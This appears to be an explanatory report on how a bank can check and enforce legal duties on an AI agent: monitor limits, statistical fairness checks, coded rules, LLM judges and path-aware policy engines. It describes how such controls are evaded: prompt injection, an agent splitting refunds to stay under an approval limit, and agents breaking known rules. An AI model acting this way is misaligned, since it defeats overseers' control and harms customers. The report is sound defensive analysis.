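Pandey and colleagues prove that better engineering cannot remove this limit. They consider a rule that two runs must produce the same output if they match in everything the agent is allowed to take into account. A single run always satisfies this rule because there is no other run to compare it with. A control that examines runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore approve every run.

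Pandey and colleagues illustrate this with a scheduling assistant that is allowed to consider which calendar slots are free, but not why the others are busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, it is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Nine language models acted as judges, with 30 trials each. When shown one step at a time, eight never objected, and the ninth objected in three trials, compared with one for a harmless version. When shown both runs together, eight caught the difference every time, and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17 trials. None of the six published designs for agent controls they surveyed compares runs.

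A control can create unequal treatment even when it applies its own rule correctly every time. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing some of a system's possible behaviours never breaks a safety property but can break a policy about many runs. Suppose the agent grants relief to 60% of each of two groups, and the bank then adds a control that blocks relief unless the file contains a payslip. The control blocks no approvals in one group but one in ten in the other, where more people are self-employed. The second group's approval rate falls to 54%.

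### How many decisions it takes to find a gap

To find such a gap, the bank has to compare approval rates, and it needs enough decisions to tell a real difference from chance. A standard formula gives the approximate number for each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 0.60 and 0.54. Setting z₁ to 1.960 gives the usual 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The expression in square brackets measures how much the rates vary by chance.

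n = 7.85 × (0.2400 + 0.2484) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 1,065

The bank therefore needs about 1,065 decisions in each group, or 2,130 in all. It would then report any observed gap above about 4.2 percentage points, and would detect a true gap of six points about four times in five.

The number of decisions needed depends heavily on the size of the gap, because the formula divides by the gap's square. A gap between 60% and 50% takes about 385 decisions per group to detect, while a gap between 60% and 57% takes about 4,230. Detection also takes longer when one group is small. If only one applicant in ten belongs to the worse-treated group, the bank needs about 600 decisions from that group and 5,400 from the other. At 500 hardship decisions a month, that takes a year, compared with a little over four months for groups of equal size.

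An auditor also needs enough cases to detect the six-point gap, and one who samples 100 files from each group has only about a 14% chance of detecting it. The bank can instead run the same statistical test continuously on all its decisions and report a gap as soon as there are enough cases. An enforcement tool can run such checks too. One of EnfGuard's example policies raises an alert when a statistical test identifies a data centre as an outlier for how often its servers reboot within half an hour.

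A standing check produces more false alarms because it tests repeatedly. If the bank tests each month's new decisions at the 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the agent treats everyone alike. A stricter threshold lowers that risk, but the bank then needs more decisions to detect a real difference in treatment.

The check also requires data on which group each person belongs to, and the bank must be allowed to use it. Banks normally know their customers' ages but often not their ethnic origin. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, and US rules generally bar lenders from asking for it outside mortgage lending. Without the data, neither the bank nor its auditor can make the comparison directly.

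Finally, the bank must treat customers in similar circumstances alike, and raw approval rates do not account for those circumstances. If one group has larger debts on average, a 54% approval rate for that group might be justified. Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. The bank therefore has to compare customers with similar incomes and debts, which again requires more decisions. A significant gap is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove discrimination.

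This comes late for customers, because by the time the worse-treated group has had its 1,065 decisions, about 64 of its members have missed out on relief they would have received at the other group's rate. Before launch, the bank can instead compare the agent's runs on pairs of invented files that differ only in the customer's age. It must run each pair many times, since an agent can decide the same file differently on two attempts. Invented files may also not reproduce whatever causes the gap among real customers, such as the missing payslips.

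Pandey and colleagues also suggest preventing breaches by withholding information the agent is not allowed to consider. The bank can remove age and ethnic origin from hardship files, but a name, a postcode or a mention of grandchildren may still reveal them.

### Standards that need judgement

The bank's last duty, to treat each customer fairly, has no agreed test, so a control can't enforce it until somebody decides what counts as a breach. Two experienced reviewers can read the same hardship file and disagree about whether the agent gave enough weight to a customer's illness.

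Translating law into rules always involves some judgment. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić note that software can check whether a control can enforce a rule, but that legal experts have to judge whether the rule is faithful to the law. For fairness, the experts may not agree on any rule.

A bank could use a language model to judge each decision before it takes effect. Ray analyses such judges on an easier question, whether an email contains personal data. A judge can err by missing breaches or by blocking permitted actions. The information available to it determines the best possible trade-off between these errors, and Ray shows that combining several judges cannot improve on that trade-off unless they add information.

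That trade-off can mean blocking most legitimate instructions. Ray had 23 models score the same 132 instructions, of which 35 were malicious. When Ray calibrated one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, to miss no more than 10% of the malicious instructions, it also blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. Gemma-2-9B is a small model, but none of the other 22 was measurably better at telling the two kinds apart. With a target of 5%, the method blocked every instruction for all 23 models. That result reflects the test as much as the models, because the calibration used only half of the 35 malicious instructions, which is too few to certify such a low miss rate.

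The same problem would be worse for fairness. To measure how often a judge misses unfair decisions, the bank needs a large set of decisions that people agree were unfair. If its reviewers disagree, the measured error rate depends on whose opinion the bank treats as correct.

The bank can turn parts of the duty into definite steps. A control can stop the agent from rejecting a hardship request before it has opened the customer's letter and budget. It can also hold every rejection until a person has decided. These rules guarantee that the steps happen, but an agent can open a letter and give it no weight, so someone still has to read files and judge them. A language model can help choose which files to read, and its errors do less harm there than they would if it were used to block decisions.

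### Breaches outside the control's view

Even a simple prohibition fails if the control does not receive the events it needs. Schneider points out that "no sending after reading" works only if the monitor recognises every way to send and read, including obscure ones. The bank's agent might reach an outsider by email, through a calendar invitation or in a comment on a shared document. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers must make sure that each concrete action in the software reports the right event to the control.

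Detecting when the agent has read deal data is harder for this bank because the agent uses a shared document search. If the search returns an excerpt from a merger paper without the paper's label, the control records only a search. The agent's memory can cause a similar failure. If the agent reads a merger paper on Monday and saves a summary in its notes, a control that starts each task afresh will have no record on Tuesday that those notes contain deal data.

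Several agents can together cause a breach that isn't visible in any single agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm with one agent on the advisory side and another on the trading side, separated by an information barrier. The advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and then passes a task to the trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule that applies to it alone, but together they combine information that the barrier should keep apart. To detect this, the control needs a shared record of what all the agents have read.

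To stop the agent from disclosing an erased customer's details, a control has to recognise them, so the bank must keep some trace of the person it has erased. The bank could keep scrambled versions of names and account numbers and compare outgoing text against them. This would catch the customer's name but miss a description such as "the customer whose bakery failed last spring". Deleting the details that remain in the agent's memory and notes works better, provided the bank gives the control a way to do it.

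A second check from outside the control helps with all these cases. For example, a nightly job can compare the mail server's log with the control's own log. Any email that appears only in the mail server's log got past the control. An auditor can go further by creating a record for a fictitious customer, having the bank erase it and then asking the agent about that customer.

### The six duties sorted

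The table applies this sorting to the example bank, and assumes that each control works as intended.

| Duty | Form of the breach | Runtime enforcement | Rule-based check | Periodic audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marketing email without consent | Definite step | Blocks the email, if it can tell marketing from service messages | Reports breaches after sending | Tests the consent records and the control |
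| No disclosure of erased data | Definite step, partly out of view | Blocks names and numbers it recognises; misses paraphrases | Searches the agent's memory and notes for leftovers | Tests the agent with invented customers |
| Erasure requests answered in time | Missed deadline | Cannot block the breach; can track, escalate and trigger some actions | Lists open requests by age | Finds late answers, and requests that nobody logged |
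| No outside email after reading deal data | Definite step that depends on history | Blocks the email, if it knows what the agent has read and every way to send | Matches search logs with mail logs afterwards | Looks for unlabelled papers and ways around the control |
| Equal treatment of customer groups | Pattern across many cases | Cannot detect it in a single decision | Compares approval rates, given enough decisions and lawful group data | Makes the same comparison and questions its assumptions |
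| Fair treatment of each customer | Matter of judgement | Enforces required steps; holds refusals for a person | Flags files with missing steps | Reads files and judges them |

The entries depend on the system as well as the duty. If the supplier provides only logs, every "blocks" in the runtime column becomes "reports". Before signing the contract, the bank should therefore decide which actions it needs to be able to observe, suppress or cause, while it can still ask the supplier for those capabilities.

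## Turning a legal duty into a rule a machine can check

Laws rarely come in a form that a computer can test. EU law generally forbids marketing emails without consent, for example, but a mail server has no field that marks an email as marketing. Someone has to decide which emails count as marketing, and the computer then applies that decision to every customer. A firm has to write this rule whether it blocks unlawful emails or reports them with a nightly script, and both methods can use the same rule.

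### The case for fixed rules

A firm can run a rule-based check on anything it can compare with the rule. A program can check that a loan brochure states the annual cost of credit before the bank publishes it. A broker can scan each outgoing message for phrases such as "guaranteed return". Banks commonly check the day's payments against money-laundering rules in an overnight batch, and a firm can check the log of an agent's tool calls in the same way.

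The main advantage is repeatability. An agent's decisions can vary, but the same version of a rule always gives the same answer for the same data, so the bank or an examiner can rerun last March's check and get the original result. The result is also easy to explain, because the report can show which clause was broken and the data that broke it. Once the bank has written the rule, checking every email the agent sends takes little more effort than checking a hundred, whereas an auditor can read only a limited number of files.

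In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) reports the same argument from supporters of automated government, who say that a computer interprets the rules identically in every case. But this consistency also means that a misreading built into a program affects everyone's cases, not just those handled by one clerk.

The laws that people turn into code tend to have a mathematical structure, such as a clear formula, according to *The Legislative Recipe* (2021). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that only prescriptive rules are easy to turn into code, and that a person needs to make the decision when a provision requires judgement.

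### From clause to rule in seven steps

The example bank's duty not to send marketing email without consent is one of its easier duties to translate into a rule a machine can check, but doing so still requires several decisions that the law leaves open.

1. Pick the clause. Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a firm sends marketing by email, and national laws put it into effect. It lets a firm email existing customers about similar products if they have had a chance to object. The bank decides not to use this exception and writes that down, so that nobody later mistakes the bank's stricter rule for the law.
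2. Fix the terms. A refund confirmation is not marketing, but one that ends with a credit card offer probably is. The bank approves a list of templates for service messages and treats every other email as marketing. This will flag some harmless emails, but no one has to guess what an email is for.
3. Name the data fields. The rule needs the template, the customer, the time of sending, and the start and end of each period of consent. These values should come from the bank's own systems. An agent that labels its own emails could label an advertisement as a service message.
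4. Write the condition. An email complies if the customer's consent was in force when the agent sent it.
5. Add the exceptions. Service templates need no consent. The bank must also decide what happens when data is missing, and here it treats a missing record as a refusal.
6. Test the rule on past cases. Suppose a customer consents in January, withdraws in March and consents again in June. A first draft that stores only the latest consent and the latest withdrawal would find both and report a lawful email in July as a breach. The bank therefore has to store each period of consent separately.
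7. Record the version, who approved it and when it took effect. If the law changes in June, a check on May's emails still has to use May's rule.

The result is short when written as policy as code, which means rules in a language that a computer can run and test. This version is in Rego:

```rego
package bank.marketing_email

# Duty: no marketing email without the customer's consent
# Version 1.1, in force from 1 December 2026

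default compliant := false

compliant if input.template in data.service_templates

compliant if {
    some period in data.consents[input.customer_id]
    period.start <= input.sent_at
    not ended(period)
}

ended(period) if period.end <= input.sent_at
```

The "default" line makes every email a breach unless one of the next two rules clears it. The first clears service templates. The second clears an email if consent began before it was sent and had not ended by then.

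Even this small rule can report a lawful email as a violation. If the bank's database stores null, an empty value, as the end date of a consent that is still running, the rule treats the consent as ended because Rego ranks null below any number. A single test case with an open-ended consent would reveal the error, but a lawyer reading the code probably would not notice it.

### Rego, Cedar and temporal logic

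Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine (a component that evaluates rules and returns a decision). Rego can search lists of records, count them and add up amounts, so it works well for the consent periods. But it keeps no memory between decisions, so for the rule on restricted deal data, the bank's software would have to supply a list of what the agent has already read.

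Amazon designed Cedar for access permissions. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a particular user or program on a particular resource, under stated conditions. Cedar refuses any action that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids an action overrides every policy that permits it. The language has no loops, so other software would have to search the consent periods and give Cedar a yes or no. This simplicity lets tools prove facts about a whole set of policies, for instance that a new version allows nothing the old one refused.

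Temporal logic describes the order of events. The duty on deal data takes one line, in which "once" means "at some earlier time":

always (outside_email → not once deal_data_read)

Some versions can also measure time, which lets the bank write its duty to answer a customer c who asks for erasure:

always (erasure_request(c) → eventually within 28 days answer(c))

The law allows one month, but a request that arrives on 1 February is normally due on 1 March, only 28 days later. A rule that allows 30 days would therefore miss some late answers. The enforcement tool EnfGuard uses a logic for writing rules of this kind, but few lawyers or programmers can read it with confidence.

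A fourth family of languages handles exceptions well. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which each rule creates an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and a separate ranking determines which rule applies if two conflict. For example, one rule can forbid a phone company to close a complaint, and a higher-ranking rule can permit it if the customer agrees. Statutes have a similar structure, often stating a general rule and qualifying it several pages later.

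| Language | Expresses well | Needs help with | Duty at the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rego | Conditions on detailed records, totals and counts | Earlier events, which other software must supply | Marketing consent |
| Cedar | Who may do what, and under which conditions | Searches through lists, earlier events | Which tools the agent may use |
| Temporal logic | Order of events and deadlines | Readers without training in logic | Deal data, erasure deadlines |
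| Defeasible deontic logic | General rules with exceptions | Connection to a live system | A full set of rules on closing hardship cases |

The choice of language matters less than the earlier steps, because if the bank's list of service templates is wrong, a rule written in any of the four languages will apply the wrong list.

### Programmers and lawyers who read the same law differently

Even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that issues speeding tickets. All of them received the speed limits and the same sensor data from a car on an hour-long commute. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

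The law does not specify whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds. An officer with a speed gun takes a single reading and never has to decide, but the programmers did. They also had to choose whether to allow a margin, and the car had gone over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. Some programmers had to implement the letter of the law, while others received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked (Ars Technica, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, 2013). The researchers recommended such specifications and rigorous testing. When they asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption for herself (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

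These programmers were students with no legal training, but experienced coders also disagree. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Working alone, they agreed on the meaning of about half the terms and only 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common vocabulary and tried again, agreement rose to 85% of terms and between 26% and 53% of rules. Agreeing on terms first therefore helps a great deal, but roughly half the rules or more still differed.

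Differences like these can affect real outcomes. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied the admissible readings of Italy's electoral law to data from the 2022 general election and found that the choice of reading changed who won some seats.

A firm may also want a gap between the written rule and the coded one. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators wrote many laws expecting the police to use discretion, so enforcing them every time makes them harsher. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes a deliberate gap between baseball's strike zone, a seemingly clear rule, and what the sport's automated system enforces. A bank has less freedom to be lenient with a legal duty than with its own policy. Any margin it does allow should appear in the rule with somebody's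 approval, because otherwise a programmer will choose it.

### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In 2004, Colorado began using a new computer system to decide who qualified for public benefits, without testing whether its rules matched the law. Citron found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Other errors gave benefits to people who did not qualify, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

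The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. In the state auditor's samples, 72% of food stamp applications and 41% of Medicaid cases contained at least one error, though some of these errors may not have come from the rules. Staff reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault.

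The supplier had not tested whether the coded rules matched the policy, and the state launched the system statewide after a 20-day pilot in a few counties. Corrections were also slow, and the rule on cancer patients stayed in place for about two years after a newspaper reported it. Meanwhile, staff entered invented data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. An auditor who saw only the records might have mistaken the invented data for facts about the applicants.

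Rules can be expensive to maintain even if they cost little to run. Colorado still uses its benefits management system and has paid Deloitte $30–50 million a year since 2018, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). That pays for programming maintenance and updates to the whole system, not only its rules. Upturn (2024), a US non-profit, published a complaint alleging that Texas's system failed to automate its eligibility rules accurately.

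Private firms have less reason than a state to make such errors public. In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger argued that programmers make legal choices when they write companies' risk and compliance software, and that managers and regulators may never see those choices. A review in the online law journal Jotwell recommended the article because much of the debate after the financial crisis had focused on new institutions and rules.

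### Who can catch a wrong rule

Having a lawyer read the code is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for statutes, reports a test in which French lawyers who had taken a two-hour course read code containing a planted bug. Seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of those seven spotted the bug. The paper calls this very encouraging after so little training, and the lawyers' unfamiliarity with the US tax law in the test may have added to the difficulty, but it is a poor result for a bank that relies on a lawyer's signature.

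Comparing a coded rule with real outcomes is a better test, because it does not depend on how the rule's coder interpreted the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) coded the Korean law that decides whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise, then compared the results with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. At first the rule agreed with 83–86% of them. Adding one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised this to 89–90%. The provision is not in the main text of the statute, so a coder working from that text alone would have missed it.

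The companies' disclosures also helped with a provision whose meaning is disputed. They supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where two readings gave different answers. They do not settle the legal question, since companies can misread the law too.

The example bank could do something similar with its rule on marketing emails. If the same person writes the rule and the test cases, passing the tests shows only that the code matches that person's interpretation. Complaints that an ombudsman has upheld or rejected would give the bank independent answers to test against, though probably only a small set, and one skewed towards disputes.

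### Fixed thresholds and money laundering

Banks have used fixed rules for decades in transaction monitoring, the search for signs of money laundering in customers' payments. The simplest rules are thresholds, such as the requirement in fiscal year 2023 that US banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Such a rule catches every large deposit made in a single transaction and requires no judgement, but most people who deposit that much cash are honest, and anyone who knows the limit can deposit $9,500 on three different days. FinCEN, the US agency that collects these reports, received 20.8 million of them that year, compared with 4.6 million reports of activity that a firm considered suspicious.

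A bank can catch split deposits by adding up each customer's cash over a week, but this will also flag restaurants and market traders. Raising the threshold will reduce these false positives but miss more launderers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 of a bank's million customers launder money in a given month, and a rule flags 60% of them and 1% of everyone else. It catches 300 launderers, misses 200 and flags 9,995 innocent customers, so only 2.9% of its alerts are correct. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 3,400 hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 21 people. A higher threshold might flag 40% of launderers and 0.5% of everyone else. That would halve the false alerts, but the bank would miss 300 launderers instead of 200. Most alerts are wrong at both thresholds because launderers are rare.

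Official figures suggest that the problem continues after banks review their alerts. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities further investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports. A report that nobody pursues can still be accurate, so this is not a false positive rate. Bank staff had normally reviewed these cases before reporting them, so the share of raw alerts that lead to an investigation is presumably even lower.

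Thresholds on an agent have the same weakness. If the example bank lets its agent refund up to €50 without approval, the agent could settle a €120 complaint with three refunds of €40. It may do this simply because splitting the refund works, without intending to evade the limit. The bank can cap each customer's monthly refunds, but that rule will also stop the agent from correcting three unrelated mistakes on one account.

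### Language models that draft rules

Writing rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder translates only four or five pages of law a day. They therefore had language models translate part of Australia's consumer code for phone companies into rules, then compared the results with rules written by experts. The models always labelled obligations, prohibitions and permissions correctly, but no set-up fully reproduced more than about 69% of the experts' rules. That figure probably understates how well the models did, because some of their extra rules counted as errors even though the text justified them.

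One translation in the study listed four situations in which a company may close a customer's complaint, but left out the rule that the company must otherwise keep it open. Each line was correct, but the translation prohibited nothing. A reviewer checking each line separately would miss this, but would find it by testing a case in which none of the four situations applies.

The system in *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) has a harder task. It reads a firm's design documents, picks out the sentences that contain security rules and links each extracted rule to its source. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had listed themselves for a human resources tool and 19% of those for a tool used by a security team. None of the other three models found more than 18% for either tool.

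These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better, but the improvement is hard to measure. In November 2026, Bae gave four language models different selections of the law and had them write the Korean rule. In an exploratory analysis, supplying the right provisions appeared to help more when Bae graded the results against Bae's own reading of the law than against the companies' disclosures. Part of that difference came from how Bae had set up the comparison, but a bank that grades drafts against its own lawyer's reading could similarly overestimate their quality.

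Horner and colleagues also found that the models' output varied even with the settings fixed to prevent it. This does little harm in drafting, because once a person has approved a rule and the bank has recorded its version, the rule gives the same answer every time, whoever or whatever drafted it.

### Language models that judge cases

Kholkar and Ahuja's system lacks that protection because it puts the extracted rules into another language model's instructions instead of turning them into code. The instructions also include examples of permitted and forbidden messages. The model judges each message entering or leaving the application and gives a short reason. Engineers review the instructions before use, but the model makes each judgement anew.

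Such a judge is useful because it can read free text. The bank's rule on marketing emails passes anything that uses a service template, even if the agent has added a credit card offer in the last paragraph. A language model could detect the offer. It could also flag a hardship refusal that never mentions the customer's illness.

In tests with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application, GPT-4o judged between 68% and 73% correctly, and Gemma 1B, a much smaller model, 32–42%. Kholkar and Ahuja regard GPT-4o's accuracy as useful for a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to people. Even at 73%, though, a bank whose agent sends 1,000 emails a day would get about 270 wrong judgements daily. The accuracy figures also don't separate missed breaches from false positives. The tests included deliberate attacks, so the rates could differ on ordinary messages.

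Newer models may make fewer errors without making their judgements repeatable. Even if a bank logs the instructions, the model's version and its answer, an examiner who reruns the case may get a different answer, and after the supplier retires the model, the examiner cannot rerun it at all. A language model's explanation is also less useful than a rule's report of which condition decided the case, because the explanation may not reflect what determined the model's answer.

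This is easier to accept if the judge model only selects emails for a person to read. The bank can then keep the fixed rule as the test for a breach and use the model to find cases that the rule's definitions miss. If the model often finds offers in refund emails, the bank can remove the agent's free-text field from the template, so that a rule can check these emails again without the need for judgement.

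### Training the agent to follow the law

A more ambitious alternative is to design the agent itself to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because an agent that can do an expert's computer work could also use that ability to commit crimes and other legal wrongs. It also proposes that the law impose duties on agents directly without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with that of entities in Spanish law that lack legal personality.

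Training could cover more situations than any set of rules, because a bank codes only the duties it has thought of. An agent with a good general knowledge of the law might decline to put a customer's diagnosis in a calendar invitation even if no rule mentions calendars. It might also weigh an individual's circumstances in a hardship case, which a fixed rule cannot do.

The main doubt, raised by Hernandez Delgado, is whether developers can train agents to comply with the law in a way that lasts. O'Keefe and colleagues call their own account a first step that leaves many important questions open. Agents may also break rules they know, as they sometimes did in Huyut's simulated bank even after finding a relevant section of the policy. That experiment tested ordinary models with access to a policy, so it does not show how well an agent trained specifically on the law would do.

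Trained behaviour is also the hardest of these approaches to document for an examiner. The bank can't point to a line of code or compare the rule with last year's version. Its best evidence is the failure rate on a set of test cases, which it runs many times after each update from the supplier. For marketing consent, a coded rule is easier to defend because the bank can say exactly what a breach is. The case for relying on training is stronger in hardship decisions, where the bank has no complete rule to use instead.

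## Stopping a forbidden action before it happens

A coded rule can stop a forbidden action only if a policy engine applies it to the agent's tool calls before they take effect. Even with perfect rules and a fast engine, a forbidden email will go out if the engine has no record of what the agent read earlier, or if the agent can send mail without going through the engine.

### From proposed action to decision

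Suppose the example bank's agent has read a merger paper and now tries to email a customer about a late fee. The engine deals with the email like this:

1. The model produces a tool call that contains the recipient and text of the email.
2. The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, holds the call and sends the details to the policy engine.
3. The engine looks up its record of the execution path so far, which shows that the agent has read restricted deal data.
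4. It looks up any other facts the rules need, such as the customer's consent record or what the bank's other agents have read.
5. It evaluates every rule that applies. The rule on deal data forbids the email, so the engine refuses it.
6. The mail server never receives the email. The engine logs its decision, and the harness passes the refusal back to the model, which chooses another step.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a short summary of each task and updating it after every step, which keeps each check quick because the engine rarely needs to reread the whole path. The summary might hold the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, the number of steps so far, and whether a person has given approval. But the bank has to decide in advance what goes into it. If the bank later adds a rule about health data, the rule can't work until the summary also records when the agent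 reads health data.

Some checks need to run only once, before a task begins. For example, the engine can compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the agent's instructions and tools, and refuse to start the agent if the hash differs from the one the bank registered. This would detect an added tool, but not a supplier's update to the underlying model unless the bank had also registered the model's version.

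Enforcement also depends on where the engine gets its facts. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a shop that offers bulk discounts to its best customers. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A rule can require at least 50 items, but the engine can't confirm that the customer asked for that many. The example bank has the same problem with refunds. If the agent supplies both the fee and the refund amount, checking that the refund doesn't exceed the fee proves little, so the engine should get the fee from the account system.

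### Prompts, permissions and policies that use the path

Many firms first try to control an agent by adding instructions to its prompt or limiting its tools. The table compares these methods with a path-aware policy, using the example of the bank's duty not to send outside email after reading deal data.

| | Instruction in the prompt | Access permission | Path-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | The model | The agent's identity and the tool it asks for | Those two, plus the details of the call, earlier steps and shared facts |
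| How it handles the duty | Tells the agent not to send the email | Removes outside email or document search altogether | Blocks outside email only after the agent has read deal data |
| Main weakness | The model can ignore or misread it | It blocks too much or too little | It fails if the record of earlier steps is wrong |

An instruction in the prompt is still useful, since an agent that usually follows the rule will have fewer actions refused. But the model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. AWS therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted and putting the control outside it.

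In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy gains by using the agent's path. In their system, built at Google, a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, a simple list of permitted tools has to include payments, which lets the agent pay any amount to any account. Sapien's policy makes the agent look up the transactions first, and then allows a payment only if the recipient appears in them as a sender and the amount appears in them too.

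The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether each policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. In a set of 97 short tasks with 949 attacks, tool lists ruled out 83–87% of the attacks and Sapien 93–95%, depending on the model. In a second set of longer tasks, where the 212 attacks misused tools that the task required, tool lists ruled out 32% and Sapien 65%. The second set is closer to the bank's problem because the bank's agent needs both document search and email.

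More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of a text, such as whether a summary is accurate, which a fixed rule can't judge. Sapien also slowed agents down on the longer tasks, which took an average of 679 seconds, compared with 548 without any policy, mostly because a model had to write the policy first. The agent's success rate with Sapien stayed within four percentage points of its rate without restrictions.

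On the longer tasks, the agent recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry, helped by a message that identified the condition it had failed to meet. On the short tasks, only 31% of refused calls were followed by a permitted one, because Sapien had usually refused the payment or message that the task required. Similarly, if a refund at the bank were wrongly refused, the agent would have no other proper way to make it.

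Sapien enforces the user's request but does not judge whether it is lawful. If an employee asks the agent to email a loan offer to every customer, a policy based on that request would allow the emails, including those to customers who have not consented. The bank would still need its own fixed rules that apply to every request.

### A score for each action

In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues set out a general framework for such rules. It treats each policy as a function:

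π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. P is the execution path so far, and s\* is the proposed action. Σ is the shared state, meaning facts about all the firm's agents, such as which of them have read deal data. The output is the probability that the action would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

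In these terms, an access permission is a policy that ignores P and Σ and returns only 0 or 1. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy, because it only makes some paths less likely and does not evaluate anything. The shared state lets the engine enforce an information barrier between two agents even when neither agent's own path contains a breach.

The engine combines the scores of all its policies into one:

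v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Two of the paper's sample policies show how this works. One scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If that data is graded 3 out of 5, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The other policy's score rises with the number of steps the agent has taken, so at step 10 of a permitted 100 it is 0.1. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.64. The bank sets the thresholds for pausing or blocking an action.

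A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a breach. Scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, so that about 60% of the actions scored at 0.6 turn out to be breaches. Here, one score is a ratio of sensitivity grades and the other is a step count. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that calibration requires many paths on which people have marked the breaches, and that the system they describe uses its scores to measure severity. To check even the single score of 0.6 to within ten percentage points, the bank would need people to judge about 92 actions with that score.

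The formula also assumes that breaches of different policies are independent. The assumption makes little difference in this example, because the true probability would be 0.6 if every action that broke the second policy also broke the first, and 0.7 if no action broke both. But the error can grow with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 also give a combined score of 0.64, although if all twenty respond to the same fact, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

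Another problem is that the framework uses the last step's score as the score for the whole task. The firm tries to get the most useful work done while keeping the expected total of these final scores within a "risk budget". Kaptein and colleagues argue that each step's score already reflects the path, since the policies take earlier steps into account. But the score measures whether the proposed action would be a breach, not whether an earlier one was. Suppose the engine lets the email through at 0.64 and the agent then finishes by saving a harmless note at step 11. The final score is only 0.11, all of it from the length of the path, so the email's 0.64 does not count against the budget.

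An action the engine stopped can also count against the budget. When the engine ends a task, the refused action's score becomes the final score, so an email that scores 1 counts in full even though nobody received it. A firm could write each policy to keep returning a high score after a breach, but it is simpler to report the number of breaches that went through separately from the number the engine stopped.

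Most of these difficulties disappear if every policy returns only 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise, so there are no probabilities to calibrate. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to work this way, and the bank's rules on marketing consent and deal data do. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing the policy engine that the paper uses as its example. But the argument that some rules can't be checked without the path doesn't depend on that product, and Sapien's results support it.

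### Four data protection rules under attack

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested path-aware rules on duties much like the example bank's. Their monitor, C-Trace, checks every message and tool call against four rules drawn from the GDPR:

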